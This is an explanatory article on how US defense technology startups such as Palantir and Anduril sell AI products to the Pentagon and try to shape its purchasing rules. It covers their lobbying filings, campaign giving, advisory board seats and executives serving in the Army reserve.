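# Defense technology startups as political actors in AI policy

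## The companies, and how the Pentagon buys technology

Defense technology startups are companies that grew with venture capital and sell largely to militaries. The best known are the American companies Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, Scale AI and Saronic. Since about 2015, such companies have sold the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) software, drones and other products that use artificial intelligence (AI), and have tried to change how it buys, tests and uses them. The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since 2025. The companies lobby, their executives and investors give to campaigns and sit on advisory boards, and some of their staff have moved into government. People disagree about how much they have shaped American policy on military AI, which depends partly on what they sell and how the Pentagon buys it.

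### What the companies sell

Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, launched Palantir in 2003 with Alex Karp, a law school classmate, and a few Silicon Valley colleagues. Thiel thought the kind of software PayPal used to catch fraud might also find terrorists. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, describes Palantir's main products using procurement records and declassified documents. Foundry pulls a customer's scattered data into one coherent store. Gotham helps defense and intelligence users identify targets in that data and decide which forces and weapons to send. By 2025 the Army alone had 75 contracts with Palantir, which it combined into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir has been publicly traded since 2020 and is no longer a startup.

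Palantir's most widely used military product is the Maven Smart System, which gives commanders one view of data from satellites, drones, radar and phones, with AI tools for choosing targets. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract in 2024 was to bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. By September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

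Anduril makes autonomous weapons and the software that runs them. Palmer Luckey and other technology entrepreneurs founded it in 2017, and its first big product was a line of surveillance towers on the Mexican border. A program called Lattice merges the towers' camera and sensor data, identifies people and objects, and alerts Border Patrol agents. Anduril then put Lattice into drones and munitions. The Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics the first production contracts for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Scanlon (2026) reported the awards in June, in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. The first aircraft left Anduril's Ohio factory a month later, according to Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*.

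Shield AI sells Hivemind, software that pilots drones, and won Navy and Coast Guard contracts in 2024. Scale AI evaluates AI models and labels data, meaning that people sort and mark up raw images and text so that an AI model can learn from them. The Army has spent more than $100 million on this labeling since 2021. Saronic builds drone boats. These companies are often each other's suppliers as well as rivals. Toh and Ayoub point out that Shield AI, for example, relies on Palantir for key components.

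All of them are small compared with the primes, the five large traditional contractors: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. Toh and Ayoub count $903 million in defense revenue for Palantir in fiscal 2025 and $912 million for Anduril, against $35 billion for RTX and $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, which is about 42 times the two startups' combined total. Anduril's defense revenue typically rose 143 percent a year between 2016 and 2025 and Palantir's 54 percent, although Anduril started from nothing, and high percentage growth is easier from a small base. The public totals may miss some sales, since Pentagon units with intelligence missions can keep their AI spending classified.

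A prime contractor with dozens of long-running programs can tolerate the Pentagon's slow buying, but a young company with one product and a few years of investors' money often can't. Defense startups have therefore treated purchasing rules as a political cause from early on, even though the rules look like a technicality to outsiders.

### How the sector formed

In the fall of 1993, William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, invited about two dozen defense executives to dinner at the Pentagon and told them that military spending would fall and stay low. The industry calls the dinner the "Last Supper". Over the next two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 firms to five, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

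People draw opposite lessons from this history. *The Defense Reformation*, a widely read 2024 essay by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, opens with the dinner. Sankar argues that it began a long separation between commercial innovation and defense, and he calls for speed, competition and less regulation. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, start from the same mergers but blame outsourcing. They argue that from the 1980s on, the government gave up its own ability to develop and manage technology, that competition declined anyway, and that renting software from a few AI companies repeats the mistake. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former director at the intelligence agencies' venture fund In-Q-Tel, attributes the Pentagon's lag to spending on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the equipment they needed. Her account doesn't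 rule out the others, but if she is right, contractors and red tape explain less of the lag.

The startups won their first big victory under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, a 1990s law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before it pays for custom ones. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army under the act for planning to commission a custom system as the next version of DCGS-A, the Army's network for collecting and sharing battlefield intelligence. Palantir won the case and later a contract. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Palantir's executives still complain that the act "may be the most violated law on the books".

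By then the Pentagon was also courting Silicon Valley. In April 2015 Ash Carter, President Obama's defense secretary, announced the Defense Innovation Unit at Stanford University, at first with "Experimental" in its name. It opened an office in Mountain View, a few miles from Google's headquarters, to sign contracts with technology companies in months instead of years. The strategic reasoning came from Carter's deputy, Robert Work, who had argued that the military needed AI and automation to stay ahead of China and Russia, and that commercial companies were now ahead of the Pentagon in both. Palantir did not have to persuade Carter of this, and Anduril did not yet exist.

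Project Maven followed in 2017 as a pilot program to build computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images, for the huge volume of drone and satellite footage that human analysts had no time to watch. Google was the main industry partner. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested, and Google let the contract lapse. Toh and Ayoub list Palantir among the project's original partners, and Toh and Mullins write that it quickly took over the work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also names Anduril, Amazon Web Services and, later, Anthropic among the companies that carried it on. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir owns and licenses to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development.

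### One product, from idea to production

The Army's purchase of TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, shows how buying works when it goes well. TITAN is a truck-mounted ground station that takes in data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors. Its AI software proposes targets for long-range weapons.

The Army conceived TITAN, and the first company to work on it was Northrop Grumman, a prime contractor. In 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit and an Army office chose the company to build two prototype ground stations that would demonstrate some of TITAN's planned functions, according to Defense News' *Army to get two new ground station prototypes in 2022* (2020). The unit often finds its suppliers through a commercial solutions opening, in which the Pentagon describes a problem and leaves the design to industry. Companies pitch with short papers, slides and video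 demonstrations, and officials judge each pitch on its merits without a fixed list of criteria. They can choose several companies at once.

The Army took longer over the next stage. Palantir and Raytheon each spent a year on a full design, under a program to modernize the ground stations of DCGS-A, the network Palantir had sued over. More than 140 intelligence analysts and maintainers tried the designs and asked for changes, according to the U.S. Army's *TITAN update*. In June 2022 each company received $36 million to build a prototype in 14 months, Defense Daily reported.

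Both awards were other transaction agreements, contracts that are exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. NASA first used them in the 1950s, and the Pentagon long kept them for research and prototypes. The two sides can negotiate nearly everything, including who owns the software and the data. A passage of fewer than 150 words in the defense authorization act for 2016 made the agreements very useful to startups by letting the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production without a second competition. Their use has grown steeply since then. But Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under Obama and encouraged such agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor to account.

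These agreements suit AI companies in particular, because developers improve a model by repeatedly testing it on real data and changing it, and a contract with fixed specifications makes that harder. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision makers at AI firms, who preferred contracts that were negotiable, quick to arrange and flexible enough to allow iteration. They also found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its usual way of contracting, which weakens the claim that its rules drive such companies away. However, his sample included only people willing to talk about the Pentagon as a customer.

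In March 2024, after a demonstration of both prototypes, the Army chose Palantir over RTX and awarded Palantir a further agreement worth $178.4 million for ten prototypes, according to the Army's announcement (Nesaw, 2024, *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype*). In October 2025, the Army was preparing to decide on production in the first half of 2026 (Minadeo, 2025, *ATI-inspired sprint yields new TITAN ISV prototype*). On September 1, 2026, it placed production orders worth $127 million with Palantir, which leads the work and supplies the software, and $65 million with Anduril, which builds the hardware. The orders cover eight systems over 18 months, and the Army expects to place another order in fiscal 2027 (Smith, 2026, *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*).

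Two and a half years passed between Palantir's win and the first production order. People in the trade call this gap the valley of death, because a young supplier with a working prototype but no lasting contract can run out of money while it waits. Palantir got through it easily, since it was a large listed company and the Army paid it for more prototypes in the meantime. TITAN also had its own line in the Pentagon's development budget. *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) EMD*, HigherGov's copy of the budget data, shows that line rising from $55 million in 2022 to $132 million in 2024. A military program with its own continuing budget line is called a program of record, and the U.S. Army's *TITAN pre-prototype illuminates the way forward* already used that term for TITAN when the Army had only an early test version to show. A startup whose product nobody in the Pentagon has planned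 for has no such line. It must first persuade an office to want the product, then wait for that office to get it into a budget.

Primes run into delays too. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, shares the startups' complaint. In July 2026 it found that the Pentagon "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget".

POGO, a group that monitors government spending, explains that US law also requires operational testing before a major weapon goes into mass production. In these tests, ordinary users operate the weapon in realistic conditions. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees the testing, says evaluators judge whether a system is effective, suitable for the troops who must use and maintain it, able to survive an enemy's attacks, and lethal.

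There is less public evidence on TITAN. Soldiers used the prototypes for four years, and their comments changed the design. In August 2026 the Army ran TITAN in a large exercise in the Mojave Desert, where officials said it combined satellite imagery and signals intelligence to locate targets more accurately. The project manager gave only a vague answer when asked what needed improvement, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). An exercise like this can show that a system is useful, but it is not an independent test of how often the software proposes the wrong target or how often a tired analyst would notice. The testing office's report for fiscal 2025 has chapters on 28 Army programs and none on TITAN, though this doesn't prove that nobody tested it.

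### Access, match and effect

Palantir, a startup, beat RTX, a prime contractor, for the Army's TITAN ground station under the flexible kind of contract that startups favor. Palantir may have won because it built the better prototype, not because it had political influence. The Army wanted the ground station before Palantir worked on it, Congress had loosened the contract rules years earlier, and RTX competed under the same kind of agreement.

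Arguments about these companies tend to confuse three claims. The first is that a company had access, meaning contact with officials or a seat where they discuss policy. The second is that a policy matches what the company asked for, whatever the cause. The third and strongest is that the company had an effect, meaning that without its efforts the government would not have adopted the policy, or not in that form. Meetings and appointments are evidence of access, and comparing a request with a rule can establish a match. An effect is much harder to show because it requires judging what officials would have done otherwise.

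Careful writers do not always keep these claims separate. When the Pentagon overhauled its purchasing in 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the result the culmination of what Sankar and others had long asked for, which describes a match between the policy and their requests. Toh and Ayoub go further and write that the industry's promotion of AI as decisive in war has contributed to shortcuts in purchasing and testing. They may well be right, but they mostly document access and match: executives in government posts, rising lobbying budgets, and policies that suit the industry.

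The companies' effect on policy is hard to establish for several reasons. Companies lobby for what officials already favor because they are likely to win there. Officials and executives often come from the same institutions and hold the same views before they ever meet. Christian Brose, now Anduril's chief strategy officer, was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee before joining the company, and his belief in faster military technology may owe little to his employer. Companies like to tell investors that Washington listens to them, and their critics have their own reasons to say the same. The public record is also incomplete. For example, the Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list of its other transaction agreements but does not publish it. Palantir's 2016 suit is unusual because it left a record of a dated request and the court's ruling on it.

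Four checks help to sort strong claims of effect from weak ones.

- Did the company ask first? The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists industry figures who urged wider use of other transaction agreements, among them former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in 2018 and Sankar in 2023. None of those requests can have caused the 2016 provision on production. They could have helped to bring about a 2025 directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that made such agreements a preferred way to buy software.
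- Did it reach the people who decided? Sankar made his case to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. That is access to Congress, and the 2025 directive came from the Pentagon, so a claim of effect needs some further link between the two.
- Does the text follow the request? Shared wording, or the same unusual threshold or exemption, is far better evidence than a shared wish for speed, which almost everyone in this field professes.
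- Who else wanted the same thing? Donald Rumsfeld, as defense secretary, complained in 2001 that Pentagon rules were driving businesses away, before Palantir existed. Bowne, a military lawyer, recommended broader authority for other transaction agreements in 2023. The more independent voices there are behind a policy, the less of it one company can have caused, although a company can still decide its timing or the wording of a clause.

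## Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying is the best documented way defense startups approach the US government, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and firms that lobby federal officials to register and file a public report every quarter. The reports show what a company spent and which subjects it raised, but not what it asked for.

### What a company has to disclose

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains the rules for lobbying reports, which companies file with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, the two officials who issue the guidance. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Each report must include a good-faith estimate of total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and subject codes from a standard list. It must also name the specific issues and bills,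 the chambers of Congress and agencies the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists themselves.

A company does not have to state in its lobbying reports whether it supported or opposed a provision, what wording it proposed or which officials it met, so nobody can use the reports to check whether the text of a law follows the company's request.

The legal definitions also leave out much persuasion. A person counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one contact with a covered official, and only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their work for the client. In one example from the guidance, a defense contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss renewing a contract. The company has to include the plane ticket and part of the executive's salary in its lobbying total, but it doesn't have to name the executive. In the executive branch, covered officials are mainly White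 House staff, political appointees, and generals and admirals. A colonel who manages an Army program usually isn't one, so a company can pitch its product to that colonel without making a "lobbying contact". Technical discussions required by an existing contract don't count either.

Companies can also leave some of what they spend on public opinion out of their lobbying reports. If a company pays for advertisements that urge citizens to write to Congress, it reports the cost of planning the campaign but not the media fees. Companies need not report gifts to think tanks unless the gifts pay for lobbying. *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of the technology industry, gives two examples from Palantir. In 2023 the company set up a foundation that holds conferences and publishes a journal on technology and national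 security. It was also a corporate sponsor of an Atlantic Council commission that urged the Pentagon in January 2024 to remove bureaucratic barriers for technology companies.

### A Palantir filing, line by line

Palantir (2025) reported $1,230,000 in expenses for its own lobbying from July through September 2025. It filed the report on October 16.

Palantir chose two subject codes, "Defense" and "Government Issues". Under "Defense" it listed the Senate and House versions of the annual defense authorization bill, the defense appropriations bill, and the large budget law Congress had passed that summer. For each, it gave the same four interests: Army intelligence and readiness programs, battlefield awareness, command and control in space, and data analytics for the Air Force. The entry under "Government Issues" is a shorter version of the same list. Palantir named one lobbyist, Preston Feinberg,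 and reported contacting only the House and Senate. It listed no foreign owners or affiliated organizations.

Palantir sells software for all four interests, so it probably wanted money for those programs. The House bill's full title begins with "Streamlining Procurement", but Palantir did not mention purchasing rules alongside it. The company may have had no view on them that quarter, or thought its general wording covered them.

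The one lobbyist and two chambers of Congress that Palantir reported understate its lobbying, because outside firms report their own lobbyists and contacts separately. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a watchdog group, lists thirteen outside firms working for Palantir in the first half of 2026. Palantir paid one of them, Miller Strategies, $390,000 in those six months to lobby the White House, the Pentagon and Congress on defense policy and spending. The firm's founder was finance chair of President Trump's inaugural committee. Palantir paid another $300,000 to Ballard Partners, which has several former employees in senior administration posts. According to Sludge (2026), an investigative news site, six firms led by Trump fundraisers or former staffers, including Miller and Ballard, earned $145 million from new clients in 2025, so Palantir's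 hiring fit a wider trend. Palantir also hired two lobbyists with close ties to the Democratic Party in early 2026, NOTUS reported, when its immigration work had made it unpopular with Democrats.

Anduril's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists five subject codes and five lobbyists. The company reported contacts with Congress, the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Council and the White House budget office. The issues it listed included drones, rocket motors, export controls, border surveillance towers and "acquisition policy at Department of Defense". The filing is direct evidence that Anduril raised the Pentagon's purchasing rules with officials, but it does not show which rules the company wanted changed.

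Shield AI's report for the second quarter of 2026 gives much less detail. The company reported spending $350,000 and listed no issue or bill, according to Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress. Under the official guidance, a report should include enough detail for a member of the public to identify the issue from the report alone.

### How much the companies spend

Published lobbying totals for the same company and year can differ widely. Toh and Ayoub's Brennan Center study puts Palantir's 2025 lobbying spending at $4.4 million. Palantir's four quarterly reports for that year total about $6.0 million, according to congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings.

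Toh and Ayoub's figure almost certainly leaves out Palantir's fourth-quarter spending. They took it from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that collects lobbying and campaign data, on January 22, 2026, only two days after the fourth-quarter reports were due. Palantir spent $1.61 million in that quarter, according to Legis1, and subtracting this from $6.0 million leaves $4.4 million. Omitting payments to outside firms would not explain the gap, because the Revolving Door Project found that Palantir paid them about $3.3 million in 2025, and subtracting that would leave only $2.7 million.

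The Revolving Door Project adds the $3.3 million paid to outside firms to Palantir's $6.0 million, for a total above $9 million. This probably counts the $3.3 million twice, because the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House require a company with its own lobbyists to include payments to outside firms in its total. If Palantir followed their guidance, more than half of its $6.0 million went to outside firms.

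Toh and Ayoub write that Palantir's lobbying spending had about doubled since 2020 and was lower in 2025 than in 2024, but their 2025 figure leaves out the fourth quarter. With that quarter included, 2025 spending was roughly triple the 2020 total, which NOTUS puts at about $2 million, and slightly above the 2024 total, which the Tech Transparency Project puts at close to $5.8 million.

Toh and Ayoub consulted the same database on the same day for Anduril, Lockheed Martin and RTX, so those totals may also be missing a quarter's spending. Anduril signed its fourth-quarter report on the evening of January 20. If its total leaves out that report, and it spent about as much that quarter as in each of the other three, Anduril spent about $2.3 million in 2025, not $1.7 million. The table marks the three doubtful totals with an asterisk.

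| Company | 2020 | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | about $2 million | about $6.0 million | $2.08 million |
| Anduril | about $0.6 million | $1.7 million* | – |
| Shield AI | – | – | $0.35 million |
| Lockheed Martin | slightly more than in 2025 | $11.7 million* | – |
| RTX | slightly more than in 2025 | $10.6 million* | – |

A single quarter's lobbying spending is a poor guide to the trend. Palantir spent $2.08 million in the second quarter of 2026, its highest figure in more than a year, and Legis1 presents this as an escalation. But the Tech Transparency Project found that Palantir had spent nearly $2.6 million in the last quarter of 2023, more than Northrop Grumman and almost as much as RTX.

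Among the large AI developers, Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Palantir was spending slightly more than Anthropic, but about a third as much as Meta.

The startups spend less on lobbying than the prime contractors in dollars but far more for their size. Palantir's lobbying in 2025 came to about 0.7 percent of its defense revenue. Lockheed Martin, which has far more contracts to defend, spent less than 0.03 percent, though its total is missing one quarter. Part of the difference is that Palantir also lobbies on health care and other civilian business, and that some costs of a lobbying office don't shrink with the company.

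### Nine AI companies over a decade

In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that nine AI companies' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees also increased their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent.

The Bulletin chose companies that had recently received awards from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or that owned a large stake in a company that had. Not all of these AI suppliers are startups. Google was among the companies the office picked in 2025 to develop military uses of their models. Together, the nine companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year.

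The Bulletin's analysis was likely to find growth in lobbying spending because it started with companies that had won awards by 2026 and looked back at what they had spent. Companies that have become important suppliers will nearly always have lobbied less ten years earlier, when some of the young AI companies barely existed. The analysis would be better evidence of influence if it included similar companies that lobbied just as hard and won nothing.

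A lobbying report gives one total for all subjects, so a defense-only figure depends on how the analyst divides the money. For example, congress.wiki splits each total evenly among the issues listed. The rise in campaign donations is measured from a midterm election to a presidential one, when political giving is usually higher. The Bulletin calls the sums modest beside those of the prime contractors. Its numbers are good evidence that AI suppliers now take Congress seriously, but they can't show that the money won them the contracts.

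### Gifts to candidates

US law bars companies from giving their own money directly to federal candidates. Many instead run a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary donations from employees and gives them to candidates. The startups' PACs are very small. The Employees of Palantir Technologies Inc. PAC (2026) reported raising $36,769 and spending $42,324 in the first seven months of 2026. Anduril's PAC raised $22,684 and spent $27,551 in the first half of 2025, according to ProPublica's *Anduril Industries, Inc. Political Action Committee (Anduril Pac)*.

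Palantir chooses the recipients of its PAC gifts carefully. Its contribution report for the second half of 2025 listed seven gifts worth $21,000 in all. The two largest, of $5,000 each, went to Tom Cole, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, and Ken Calvert, who chaired its defense subcommittee. Another $3,500 went to a committee linked to John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Six of the seven recipients were Republicans, when the party controlled both chambers. Gifts of this size are better understood as a way to maintain relationships with people whose committees decide on the company's programs than as a way to buy a defense budget. They are too small for that, and these members had many larger donors.

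Larger sums are given outside company PACs. The same Palantir report lists $50,000 from the company itself to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation. Palantir also contributed an unknown amount to President Trump's White House ballroom, according to the Revolving Door Project. Founders and investors can give far more as individuals than a PAC can. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir cofounder, reportedly helped set up and was an early donor to America PAC, which supported Trump's 2024 campaign.

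### Leading the Future

Lonsdale also backs Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. A group of AI investors and companies created Leading the Future in August 2025 to oppose candidates who were "looking to slow down AI deployment". Toh and Ayoub say the group includes Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture firm invests in defense startups, as well as OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

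The founders copied a model from the cryptocurrency industry. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the Banking Committee, and Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California. Both wanted stricter regulation, and both lost. Congress passed the industry's first major bill in July 2025. Investors concluded that an industry may not need to win many seats, because a few expensive defeats can persuade other politicians to leave it alone. Brown's defeat is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points that year and Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's spending.

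One of Leading the Future's targets was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The super PAC bought advertisements that criticized him for having worked at Palantir. Bores replied that he had quit the company over ideological disagreements. NOTUS pointed out that the super PAC had taken money from a Palantir cofounder.

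The episode shows the risk of treating a donor's money as a sign of his company's policy. Lonsdale gave to a group that used Palantir's unpopularity among Democrats in its attacks, which did not help Palantir's reputation. Leading the Future also campaigns on AI regulation in general, with Pentagon purchasing and weapons testing at most a side issue. Its donors have invested in defense, but state AI laws would more directly affect many of their other investments. The group could still matter for military AI if its campaigns make members of Congress reluctant to propose any new AI rules.

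### Factories as political support

Factories can win a company support in Congress without lobbying or campaign donations. The primes have long spread the production of large weapons over many congressional districts, so that canceling a weapon would threaten jobs in many members' districts. Toh and Ayoub suggest that Anduril may be copying this approach. The company is based in California, but it has opened factories in Mississippi, Georgia and Ohio and announced another in Rhode Island.

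Anduril also had commercial reasons to expand, since it needed far more space than its California sites offered and states compete for new plants. But the plants bring a political benefit regardless of its motives, because representatives have a reason to protect programs that employ their constituents, whatever they think of autonomous weapons. Software companies such as Palantir lack this advantage, since most of their work needs no factory. That may be one reason Palantir spends so much more on lobbyists than Anduril, which has about the same defense revenue.

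### What lobbying achieves in general

Political scientists have found clearer evidence that money buys access than that it changes laws. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment with a political group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees would be donors, and described them to the rest only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. Because of the random assignment, the difference can't be due to the offices' own views.

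*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a well-known study of legislative lobbying by Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington over four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other, and in most cases nothing changed. Existing policy is hard to move, and heavy spending on one side often provokes spending on the other. These findings are reason for caution about claims that spending a few million dollars got the Pentagon's purchasing rules rewritten, since those rules had powerful defenders.

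Lobbying can be a very good investment even if it rarely changes the outcome. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Kang estimated that lobbying by energy companies had only a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but that the average return was above 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies. The same arithmetic applies to defense. If a company spent $6 million on lobbying and this raised its chance of winning a $1 billion contract by one percentage point, its expected gain in revenue would be $10 million. The company would have good reason to lobby, even though its lobbying would make no difference to the award in 99 cases out of 100.

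Lobbying may also have more effect on a single budget item than on a general rule. Few people outside the Army have an opinion on how much it should spend on one intelligence program, and a rival supplier may be the only opponent. Palantir's filing consists almost entirely of narrow budget requests like this.

Spending totals alone don't show whether lobbying leads to contracts or contracts lead to lobbying. Palantir's lobbying spending grew about sixfold between 2016 and 2025, and the company also became a more important supplier over that period. Lobbying may have helped it win contracts, but a company with more contracts also has more to protect in each budget and more money to pay lobbyists.

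## Advisory boards, appointments and executives inside the Pentagon

People from defense startups and their investors also hold positions inside the government. Some sit on advisory boards, while others serve as part-time Army officers, work alongside the Pentagon's purchasing staff, or run large parts of the department full-time. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to most of them, but they cover contract decisions much better than general policy decisions.

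### The main rule and its limits

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. In April 2025, Michael Obadal, then an Anduril executive, signed an ethics agreement that sets out the rule in detail (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). He later became under secretary of the Army, the service's second-ranking civilian. The rule also covers the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an outside employer or a company with which he is negotiating a job. It doesn't cover those of adult children or of a company he only hopes to work for in the future.

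An official with a conflict can sell the asset (divestment) or stay out of the matter (recusal). The official's superiors can sign a waiver if they judge the interest too small to affect the official's work. Regulations exempt some small holdings, including up to $15,000 of stock in a listed company. In a letter to Obadal, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, quoted the ethics office's advice that divestment is "strongly preferred" over recusal, because it rules out any chance of the official taking part in a matter affecting the investment.

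A contract is a "particular matter", and so is a rule for a small, identifiable group of companies, but a broad policy that affects many different interests usually isn't. So an Army official with Anduril shares could not help choose Anduril for a drone contract. The official could probably still help decide that the Army should buy more drones and fewer crewed vehicles, a decision that might be worth more to Anduril than any single contract.

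### Outside advisers

Advisory boards have the least formal power, since officials can ignore their advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most boards to have a balanced membership, announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their papers. They can close a meeting to discuss classified material, and boards that advise on defense often do.

Advisory board members usually count as temporary government employees, so section 208 applies to them. But a regulation lets them advise on matters that affect a whole industry, including their own employer, if the conflict comes from their job and not from a large block of shares. For example, a software executive can recommend that the Pentagon buy more software.

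The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was the most influential of these boards. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it until it closed in 2021. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The other commissioners included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. In 2022 the Pentagon chose those four companies for a cloud computing contract that Toh and Ayoub value at up to $9 billion. As some of the largest American cloud providers, they would have been strong candidates even without the commission. None of the 15 commissioners came from Palantir or Anduril.

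According to Toh and Ayoub, more than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law in 2021 with support from both parties. The commission published draft legislation with its final report, so anyone can compare its wording with what Congress passed. This makes the commission a better candidate for having affected policy than most examples in this field. The number of recommendations adopted is weaker evidence on its own, because they can range from large research programs to requests for studies, and Congress had set up the commission to tell it what to pass.

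Critics objected to Schmidt's investments. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. The Tech Transparency Project complains that he urged the government to spend more on AI research without mentioning his stakes in startups that could benefit. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule, and Congress had wanted people from industry on the commission. But readers of the commission's reports couldn't easily tell what he stood to gain, because the government had not published a list of his investments.

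The commission met mostly in private at first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the open-meeting law applied to the commission. In some of the same years, Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the Pentagon's AI principles.

A newer group of advisers has closer ties to the startups. In June 2026 the Pentagon named 15 people to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the defense secretary and two other senior officials on strategy. They include Theo Wold, a senior counselor at Palantir, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm backs Anduril, Saronic and Shield AI. Another is Blake Masters, who used to work for Peter Thiel's private investment organization and now invests in technology startups.

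Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* reports that at least eight of the board's 15 members (53 percent) have close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments. It compares this with 2003, when the Center for Public Integrity found that nine of the board's 30 members (30 percent) had ties to defense contractors. The two counts measure different things, because the 2026 figure appears to include Norm Coleman, a former senator who lobbies for Saudi Arabia, and two people from consulting firms. Without those three, it would be five of 15, or 33 percent, close to the 2003 share.

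The kind of company represented on the board has changed more clearly. Three of the new members come from Palantir, from a large venture firm or from Thiel's circle. Mike Garcia is a former congressman and former Raytheon executive. Christopher Williams, who also served on the 2003 board, runs a consulting firm whose clients include both prime contractors and startups. The board also has members with no evident stake in weapons sales, such as the magazine editor Daniel McCarthy, who saw no reason for the United States to join the 2025 war with Iran.

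### Executives in uniform

On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises senior Army leaders. According to Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025), they were to serve one weekend a month without reporting to a local post. The open-meeting law covers boards with outside members, so it does not apply to advice from the Army's own officers.

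On the day the Army commissioned the four technology executives, a spokesman said that they would work on broad topics such as recruiting technical staff and that "firewalls" would protect both the Army and their companies from conflicts of interest (Breaking Defense, *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’*, 2025). Two weeks later, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the executives would not withdraw from their companies' business with the Pentagon. In July an Army official told Defense One that nobody knew yet which projects they would work on, and the Army's lawyers still had to decide what counted as a conflict.

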